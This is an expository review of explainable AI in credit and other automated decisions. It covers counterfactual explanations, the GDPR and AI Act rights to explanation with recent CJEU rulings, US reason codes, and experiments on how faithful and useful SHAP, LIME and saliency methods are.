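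Explanations are also selective, in that people pick one or two causes and do not expect a complete list. Miller's third finding is that causes explain better than probabilities do, so "most people like you default" is unsatisfying without a reason for the defaults. Finally, explanations are social, because the explainer adapts them to what the listener believes and wants to know. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) infers from this that users need to be able to ask further questions, which they could do with MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands but cannot do with a printed bar chart.

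Miller's findings describe what people give and accept as explanations, which is not always what would serve them best. Someone who selects which causes to mention can leave out the embarrassing ones. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* refers to research on how people control information to influence what others think of them. A bank that chose the most acceptable of several true reasons would be doing what people ordinarily do.

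### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to differ for them to get another decision. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The bank does not have to reveal or simplify its model. Software searches for an input *x*′ that is close to the actual input *x* but gives approximately the desired output *y*′, by minimizing

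λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The search increases λ until the output is close enough to *y*′. The distance *d* is the sum of the changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data.

In the made-up bank score, the applicant has an income of €3,000, six enquiries and 51 points. Suppose the bank approves applicants with at least 60 points. The table gives three changes that would each be enough for approval, with their distances for two datasets. In dataset A, incomes typically vary by €1,000 and enquiries by two. In dataset B, incomes typically vary by €2,000 and enquiries by one.

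| Change | New score | Distance, dataset A | Distance, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,800 more income | 60 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Three fewer enquiries | 63 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| €200 more income and two fewer enquiries | 60 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

For the same model and applicant, the smallest change is the combination in dataset A and the higher income in dataset B. The explanation therefore has to include the measure of distance, just as an attribution has to include its baseline. The bank could also offer several alternatives and let the applicant choose one she can act on. She cannot undo an enquiry, but she can wait until it is more than a year old.

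Advice that helps a loan applicant may be bad for the lender. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, a feature in some credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same as before. This improves their score without making them more able to repay.

Counterfactuals are less useful for contesting a decision. Suppose three of the six enquiries belong to somebody else with the same name. The correct score would be 63, and the bank should have approved the loan. If the bank tells the applicant only that she needed €1,800 more income, she has no reason to suspect the mistake. Lipton argues that an explanation useful for contesting a decision must consist of claims that someone could show to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they are. In this case, she needs to see that the bank counted six enquiries.

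### Accountability

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that interpretability is only a means to other ends and that there are often better ways to reach them. For example, an auditor can check for discrimination by comparing how often a model refuses equally creditworthy applicants from different groups, without knowing how the model works. The comparison shows that something is wrong but may not show what to fix, so this argument does not rule out using explanations for debugging.

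Researchers at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, have found that readable rules do not guarantee accountability either. In *Explaining AI systems, a problem renewed by the success of deep learning*, Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) cite a 2023 report on French public administrations that calculate benefits with ordinary rule-based programs. The administrations could not explain the results, because the code was decades old and programmers had added each change in the law on top of the last. Somebody had a reason for writing each rule, but the administrations had lost track of those reasons. Clancey had a similar problem with MYCIN, even though he could still question the physicians.

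The overview of the same series, *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (2025), says that no method has achieved consensus after more than ten years of research. Berkouk and colleagues propose a sociological reason. They describe the field as a "borderland" between the core of AI development and the public, which exposes it to conflicting demands and discourages shared scientific foundations. Jacovi's evidence of separate research communities fits this hypothesis. But Lipton argued in 2016, and Afroogh and colleagues argued again in 2026, that explanations serve different purposes. If so, it may also be wrong to expect consensus on a single best method.

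### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller (2023) proposed a different use for explanations in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* Most decision-support systems recommend one option and then justify it, which encourages people either to accept the advice without much thought or to ignore it. In what he calls evaluative AI, the person proposes the options and the system gives evidence for and against each. A loan officer inclined to approve an application would see the evidence for and against approval, but no recommendation.

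Evaluative AI keeps the person thinking about the case, but it takes more of her time and may leave a good prediction unused. Prescience predicted better than the anaesthesiologists it was helping, so they might have done worse if they had seen only the evidence and not its estimate. The approach is easier to defend when the person has information that the model lacks, such as the reason for an applicant's recent drop in income.

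### Which purposes attribution scores can serve

Attribution scores are best suited to debugging, because an engineer can check what they suggest and loses only some time if a lead is false. They helped people find the snow behind the wolves and the swapped operating rooms. A score that counted asthma as lowering the risk of death would likewise have made a doctor suspicious. But the fault has to appear as a feature that someone can recognize as out of place, which is more likely with hospital records than with pixels.

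Scores can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. They can also help someone contest a decision if they come with the recorded value of every feature. An applicant who sees "six enquiries, −20 points" can object that three were not hers. She can spot the error from the recorded value and see from the score that it is worth pursuing. Positive and negative scores are also an obvious candidate for the evidence that Miller wants to give decision-makers, provided that the baseline matches the options under consideration.

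Scores are a poor basis for advice on what to change. The sensors' Shapley values do not distinguish an alarm that either sensor can set off from one that needs both, whereas a counterfactual explanation does. Scores are also a poor basis for trust, because they do not measure how likely the prediction is to be right. Two applicants can have identical scores for every feature even if one resembles thousands of past customers and the other has a combination of income and debts that the bank has never seen. For accountability, an auditor can use a high average score for postcode to decide where to look, but the bank still has to justify using postcodes.

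## Legal demands for explanation, from 2016

Lawyers have disagreed since 2016 about whether European data protection law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for a refusal since the 1970s, but they have some choice over which reasons to give.

### The dispute over the GDPR

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. The dispute concerns five of its provisions.

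| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 22(1) | People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them |
| Article 22(3) | If a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, she can still ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision |
| Articles 13 and 14 | A company that obtains someone's data must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions |
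| Article 15 | She can request the same information herself |
| Recital 71 | The safeguards should include "an explanation of the decision reached" |

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) predicted, based on Articles 13 to 15 and 22, that the law would in effect let people ask for an explanation of any algorithmic decision about them. In their view, an adequate explanation would at least relate the input features to the prediction, so that people could see which features mattered most. This is close to what feature attribution provides.

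In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) replied that claims of a right to explanation in the GDPR confused two kinds of explanation. A company can explain how its system works in general before or after it makes a decision, but it can explain a specific decision only afterwards. They argued that the GDPR requires only the general explanation, and called this a "right to be informed".

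Wachter and her colleagues pointed out that Article 22(3) lists three safeguards, and an explanation is not one of them. Recital 71 does mention an explanation, but it is part of the preamble, and the EU's highest court had held that a recital can help to interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. They argued that the omission also looked deliberate, because the European Parliament had proposed a binding right to an explanation, the Council suggested moving it to a recital, and the final text did that. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a company collects the data, before there is any decision to explain. They concluded that Article 15 covered only the general workings of a system, based on how an earlier directive had been applied.

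In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) argued that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation whether or not one calls it that. The information has to be meaningful to the person concerned, who presumably has no technical training. They proposed judging it by what it lets her do. For example, it should let her understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. They did not want the law to prescribe a method, such as a list of the main factors, because a neural network might be easier to explain usefully in some other way.

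The drafting history is good evidence against finding the right in Article 22, but much weaker evidence about Article 15, which has its own binding words and which a person can use before or after a decision. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) thought the mixture of texts was so unclear that member states might interpret it differently. They had also doubted, in *Slave to the Algorithm*, that the explanations computer scientists had developed would provide the "meaningful information" the law requires.

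### When a credit score counts as a decision

All these rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Lenders often buy their scores from another company, so it was unclear who had made such a decision. A woman called OQ in the court papers faced this problem when a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

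In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled in the case that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (CJEU, 2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A narrower reading would have left applicants without protection, because the agency could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

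The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition with exceptions, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had considered this point ambiguous. The court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision, so cases where a loan officer weighs it against other information are still open to dispute. The court also did not specify what the agency's explanation must contain.

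### What "meaningful information" requires

The CJEU took up that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her enough information. It had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information also indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

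The city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. An expert appointed by the second court thought CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check this information.

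The CJEU, citing Recital 71 in support, held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. This use of the recital is compatible with Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's view that a recital can only help to interpret a rule, but the court reached the opposite conclusion from theirs. Its reasoning is closer to Selbst and Powles's, since it said the main purpose of the information is to let the person give her view and contest the decision.

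A company therefore has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the assessment that Dun & Bradstreet described to CK differed from the one it had used, the company had to explain the difference. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarizes the standard as letting people understand which of their data the company used and how.

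As one example, the court said it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. The applicant with 51 points in the made-up bank score could be told that three fewer credit enquiries would have got her the loan. The court did not require this form of explanation and left the Austrian court to decide whether it would be enough for CK.

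Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores the expert wanted. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU found this incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

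CK may be able to understand an explanation without being able to check it. A sentence about three fewer enquiries is easier to follow than the formula, but she has to take the company's word for it. She could have recalculated the score with the formula and her own data. The procedure for trade secrets partly makes up for this, because an authority can inspect information withheld from her, but only if someone brings the case to the authority.

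### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains an explicit right to explanation. It covers people subject to a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that used the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The Act classes systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk.

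Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply to decisions that are not solely automated, such as when a loan officer considers a score and then decides for herself. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, so after the judgment in CK's case it matters most for decisions in which a person played a real part.

The Act was due to apply generally from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. According to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the others. It is less clear whether the postponement covers Article 86, which is among the Act's provisions on remedies but applies only to systems classified as high-risk. A refused loan applicant can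 therefore count on Article 86 only from December 2027.

### Reason codes in the United States

The US rule on credit decisions is simpler. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give a specific statement of the "principal reason(s)". The lender cannot just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Because the duty is in the regulation itself, lenders would still have to give specific reasons if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed or withdrew its guidance on complex models.

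Lenders usually give the reasons as numbered codes, each with a standard sentence. In one common list, code 32 means card balances are too high compared with credit limits. A lender can turn a feature attribution into such codes in five steps.

1. Choose a baseline and calculate how much each feature raised or lowered the applicant's score compared with it.
2. Discard the features that raised the score or left it unchanged.
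3. Sort the others by how much they lowered it.
4. Keep the first few, generally no more than four.
5. Replace each of these with its code and sentence.

The baseline chosen in the first step can change the reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B allows a lender to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose the bank requires 60 points and refuses the applicant with an income of €3,000, six enquiries and 51 points.

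| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Enquiries | Reasons, in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants: €2,500 and three enquiries | 60.5 | +2.5 | −12 | Too many enquiries |
| Applicants who just passed: €4,000 and five enquiries | 60 | −5 | −4 | Income too low; too many enquiries |

Both lists are faithful to the model, but an applicant who receives the first would not learn that her income had counted against her. Some baselines produce no reasons at all. If the baseline is an applicant with an income of €2,000 and six enquiries, none of her features lowered her score, although the bank still refused her. When a model's features interact, the choice of value function can also change the reasons.

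A notice can meet the rule and still be a poor guide to what to do next. If an applicant has two defaults and either alone would have led the bank to refuse her, the defaults have equal Shapley values and the notice lists both. She may reasonably think that clearing one will help, but the bank would refuse her again.

### What a list of SHAP scores supplies

US insurance regulators have also taken an interest in SHAP. On 24 February 2026, Raymond Sheh, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, gave a talk on it to a book club run by an actuarial task force of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state regulators. Sheh was giving his own opinions, and the event does not amount to a regulatory position on whether insurers should use the method.

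In his slides *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, Sheh (2026) advises regulators to start from what an application requires and then ask whether SHAP can provide it. He classifies a SHAP explanation in three ways. It describes how feature values affected the model's output, which is more than a list of the features used. It is a "post-hoc rationalization", meaning that it only has to be consistent with the model's observed behaviour. And it is valid for a single case, so it cannot be used to predict what the model will do after a small change. In one of his examples, a driver's age of 25 adds 0.279 to a model's output, but she cannot tell from this number what the model would predict for her at 26.

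Sheh also warns that SHAP may run a model on cases that cannot exist, such as a one-year-old who is six feet tall, and that the resulting predictions may be close to random. The reason an insurer gives a customer could then depend partly on those predictions.

These limits matter to different degrees under the three laws.

| Law | What the explanation must contain | What SHAP scores supply | What is still missing |
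|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied, in a form the person can understand | The size and direction of each feature's part in the score | An account of the procedure in plain language, or the effect of a change in the data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Candidates for the main elements | How the organization used the score, and anything else it considered |
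| US Regulation B | The specific principal reasons for the refusal | A ranking from which to select them | A justified baseline and a sentence for each reason |

SHAP fits the US rule best, because that rule requires a short list of reasons and SHAP produces a ranking. It fits the GDPR less closely. SHAP scores come from the outputs of the model the lender used, so they are not invented afterward, but two models that work in entirely different ways can have the same scores. It is unclear whether a court would accept them as an explanation of the principles "actually applied".

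For the applicant with 51 points, a better explanation might not need any scores. The bank could tell her that a program calculated her score and that it refuses everyone below 60. It could add that it counted an income of €3,000 and six enquiries in the past year, that the enquiries were the main reason it refused her, and that it would have approved the loan with three fewer enquiries. She could check those facts and act on them.

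## Experiments on whether explanations are faithful and useful, from 2018

A court can order a company to explain the procedure it "actually applied", but the explanation may not be faithful to that procedure or useful to the person who reads it. Researchers have tested faithfulness mostly with experiments on models, and usefulness with experiments on people.

### Randomizing the network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this in two ways. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the maps at each stage.

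They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the map cannot explain how images relate to their labels.

| Method | Effect of random weights on the map |
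|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays the same |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stays the same |
| Integrated gradients; gradient multiplied by input | Looks similar, but the signs no longer match |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that sets negative values to zero as it passes them back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Selvaraju and colleagues had used this combination to show which details made a network choose "tiger cat", but Adebayo and colleagues' result suggests that it would have shown much the same details for a network with random weights.

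With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. One reason is that, with a black baseline, black pixels get an attribution of 0 whatever the weights are, so the map of a white digit on a black background always has the shape of the digit. The signs of the attributions did depend on the weights, and the rank correlation between the signed attributions and the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. This change isn't visible in a picture that shows only the size of each attribution.

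Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in a photograph without using a model or training data. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output, so highlighting the right object is poor evidence that a map is faithful to the model.

Passing the randomization tests is not strong evidence either. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, call sensitivity to the weights a necessary but not sufficient condition for a correct explanation. For example, the plain gradient passes them but gives both sensors 0 when the two-sensor alarm is ringing.

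### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes features from the input, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and records how the model's output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should change quickly. An insertion test starts without the features and adds them back in the same order.

The usual summary is an average over all the steps. Let *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ be the input after the removal of the top *k* of *d* features, and let *H* be the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, calculate the deletion score as

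1 − (1/*d*) Σₖ [*H*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) − *H*(*x*⁽⁰⁾)] / [*H*(*x*⁽ᵈ⁾) − *H*(*x*⁽⁰⁾)].

Each term is the proportion of the total change that has happened after *k* removals. Lower scores are better, and if the first removal causes the whole change, every term is 1 and the score is 0.

The same calculation works with the made-up bank score in place of entropy. The applicant has 51 points, and the baseline applicant, with an income of €4,000 and one enquiry, has 76. Changing her enquiries to the baseline value first raises her score to 71, which is 80% of the difference, and then changing her income raises it to 76. The deletion score is 1 − (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.1. If her income is changed first, the deletion score is 1 − (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.4. The explanation that ranks enquiries higher therefore correctly gets the better score.

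These tests are flawed because removing a feature means replacing it with something else. As Sundararajan and colleagues had objected in 2017, the output may then change because the altered input is unnatural, whether or not the feature was important.

The choice of replacement values can also determine which explanation scores better. If the baseline is the applicant with an income of €2,000 and six enquiries, replacing the enquiries changes nothing and replacing the income causes the whole change. Ranking income first now scores 0 and ranking enquiries first scores 0.5. A method therefore has an advantage if it uses the same baseline as the test.

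Deletion tests also check only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. When both sensors of the alarm are on, removing either one leaves the alarm ringing, and then removing the other silences it, so both orders score 0.5. An explanation that gives all the credit to one sensor therefore scores as well as one that divides it equally.

One response is to retrain the model without the features the explanation ranks highest and see how much worse it performs. This avoids testing the model on unfamiliar inputs, but the retrained model is no longer the one the explanation was about. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, add that people often use post hoc explanations when they have no access to the underlying model.

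Another response is to test explanations on a model whose reasoning is already known, as Ribeiro and colleagues did when they tested LIME on classifiers that used at most ten words. Nauta and colleagues list this check and a related one, in which researchers build a dataset on which a model can be accurate only by following a particular rule. Both checks provide a correct answer to compare the explanation with, but a method that succeeds on a ten-word classifier may still fail on a large network. None of these tests rules out deception, either. Krishna and colleagues cite research showing that people can deliberately make LIME and SHAP produce misleading explanations.

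### The disagreement problem

Without a reliable test of faithfulness, practitioners often compare several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always did this, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed.

The data scientists considered explanations to disagree when the methods listed different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of the 25 considered numbers from different methods not directly comparable. One recalled two explanations of a refused loan. A past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

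Krishna and colleagues based six measures on these complaints. The simplest is feature agreement, the proportion of the top *k* features that two explanations share. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method ranks income, enquiries and debt as the top three and another ranks enquiries, income and age, their feature agreement is ⅔ and their rank agreement is 0. Other measures require matching signs, or compare the order of features the user selects.

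The researchers applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models of criminal risk scores, credit risk, news topics and photographs. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes produced negatively correlated feature rankings. For news texts, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, had a correlation of only 0.001 over individual pixels.

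Some of this disagreement is expected. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients with the gradient multiplied by the input, but most pairs with one method from each group disagreed strongly. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give rates of change, while the other two methods give contributions. Both kinds of explanation can be faithful, but a user who wants to know why a bank refused a loan needs the contributions.

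Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network to find out how people choose between them. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7.0% for the gradient multiplied by the input. They justified their choice by the method's theory or how recent it was in 33% of the answers, by its fit with their intuition in 32%, and by the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data in 23%.

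Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb to resolve them, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The sample is small and half of it came from universities, but the responses are consistent with Bhatt and colleagues' interviews, in which a credit-risk company had rejected LIME because its results were counterintuitive.

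*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different explanation methods agree more about it, with the developer controlling how much they agree. Agreement does not prove that the explanations are right, because two methods can have the same flaw. But the training may help if it leads to models that are easier to explain.

### How often researchers test explanations on people

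Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported the method only with examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and this share rose slightly over the years. Only 22% included a user study, and this share stayed at around 20%. Fewer than a quarter of the papers with user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the field where people would use the method.

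This is far more than the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues reported in 2025. Part of the difference comes from their search, which looked in titles and abstracts for "human" or "user" followed closely by words such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Nauta and colleagues' figure of about one in five is a better estimate for papers that present new methods at major conferences.

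Suh and colleagues found 237 relevant papers whose abstracts suggested an evaluation with people, but 109 of them contained none. Of the 128 that did test on people, 13 did not report how many took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they found the output explainable, or compared the new method with an explanation that was obviously worse.

### Data scientists and SHAP plots

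In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists, the people who use explanations most. They observed 11 data scientists working with SHAP plots and an interpretable additive model, then surveyed 197. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Krishna and colleagues summarize the study as showing that data scientists could not use such tools effectively to debug models.

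An engineer who misreads an attribution chart may conclude that a faulty model is sound. This weakens the case for using attribution to find faults, where it is otherwise strongest. Lundberg's group used SHAP to discover that the labels of two operating rooms had been swapped, but they had invented the method and swapped the labels themselves.

### Predicting apartment prices

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether reading a model helps people use it. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

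The first experiment had 1,250 participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Four groups had a model that predicted apartment prices from either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model guessed what it would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

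People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who did not see them.

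The second experiment gave similar results with prices scaled down to the American median. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model, and those with visible coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared.

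These experiments are unusually well controlled, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They show that understanding a model and noticing its mistakes are separate abilities. However, the participants were lay people who spent a short time on each apartment. A doctor who studies a model's graphs before a hospital uses the model, as Caruana proposes, has a different task.

### When the AI is better than the person

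Many studies report that people decide more accurately with explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared such studies and found that the AI alone would have done better than the people it was helping. These studies include Lundberg's on hypoxaemia and others listed in the table, such as the one on apartment prices.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
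|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Predicting apartment prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In this situation an explanation can raise accuracy just by being persuasive. Suppose an AI correctly labels 87 of 100 reviews as real or fake, and its explanations make people accept an extra 10% of its correct answers and an extra 10% of its wrong ones. People gain 8.7 correct answers and lose 1.3, so their accuracy rises by 7.4 percentage points, although they are no better at telling when the AI is wrong.

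Bansal and colleagues therefore selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, not all of whom passed the screening, for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was either words highlighted by LIME or a phrase chosen by one of the researchers, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument. Participants earned more for correct answers.

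On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer reached 88%, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the other two tasks, adding explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only the answer and confidence. Explanations by a person did no better than LIME's on the reviews, so LIME's flaws do not seem to be the only reason the explanations did not help.

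For the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the averages don't show. This is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Highlighting evidence for the opposite answer as well seemed to reduce the problem but did not raise overall accuracy.

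For the book reviews, explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could recognize most of these mistakes without help and had learned to rely on the AI less. DARPA's programme had also found explanations more useful when the AI was wrong. The difference between the tasks suggests that explanations are more likely to expose a mistake if the person knows enough to recognize it.

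*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effects measured in 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The experiments varied widely, so this average does not rule out a benefit in a particular setting.

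### Tests with fraud analysts

Most of these participants were online workers with only a small payment at stake. Jesus and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, instead worked with professional fraud analysts, real transactions and a model already in use. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a program based on Saabas's method.

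The analysts were most accurate, but slowest, when they had only the data. Their accuracy fell when the score was added and partly recovered when explanations were added too. Without the data-only stage for comparison, the explanations would have looked like a success.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with changes that brought it closer to the analysts' normal work. They found no evidence that the explanations helped. Jesus was an author of both papers, so the different results do not come from rival groups.

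He also co-wrote *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* with Silva and colleagues. The paper compares eight definitions of the Shapley value that differ in how they fill in absent features. Existing programs for these definitions use different algorithms, which would have confounded the comparison, so the researchers trained the same type of neural network to produce the attributions for each definition, much as FastSHAP does.

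The study used five datasets, on maternal health, German credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud, and two models for each. The 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. Each participant reviewed some cases with different kinds of explanation and some with none, without knowing which definition was in use. The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest attributions, short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high", and the applicant's or customer's data. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

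The odds ratios below come from the 3,735 reviews and are adjusted for case difficulty and participant experience. A ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation for accuracy and confidence, and the average over all explanations for clarity.

| How the definition fills in absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| With average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
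| With any possible value, all equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| From the data, together (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| From the data, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| With values likely given the present ones (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| From a similar case with a different prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| From cases with a chosen range of predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

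None of the definitions reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. The standard error of the most favourable estimate, 1.19, implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or a small harm. The professionals took about 12% less time than the others on a typical case but were not measurably more accurate.

Confidence rose most clearly under three definitions, with odds ratios from 1.49 to 1.58. Accuracy did not change, and Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias in that combination. The result suggests this bias more than it demonstrates it, because participants can become surer of their decisions without accepting more of the model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues measured acceptance of a model's mistakes more directly.

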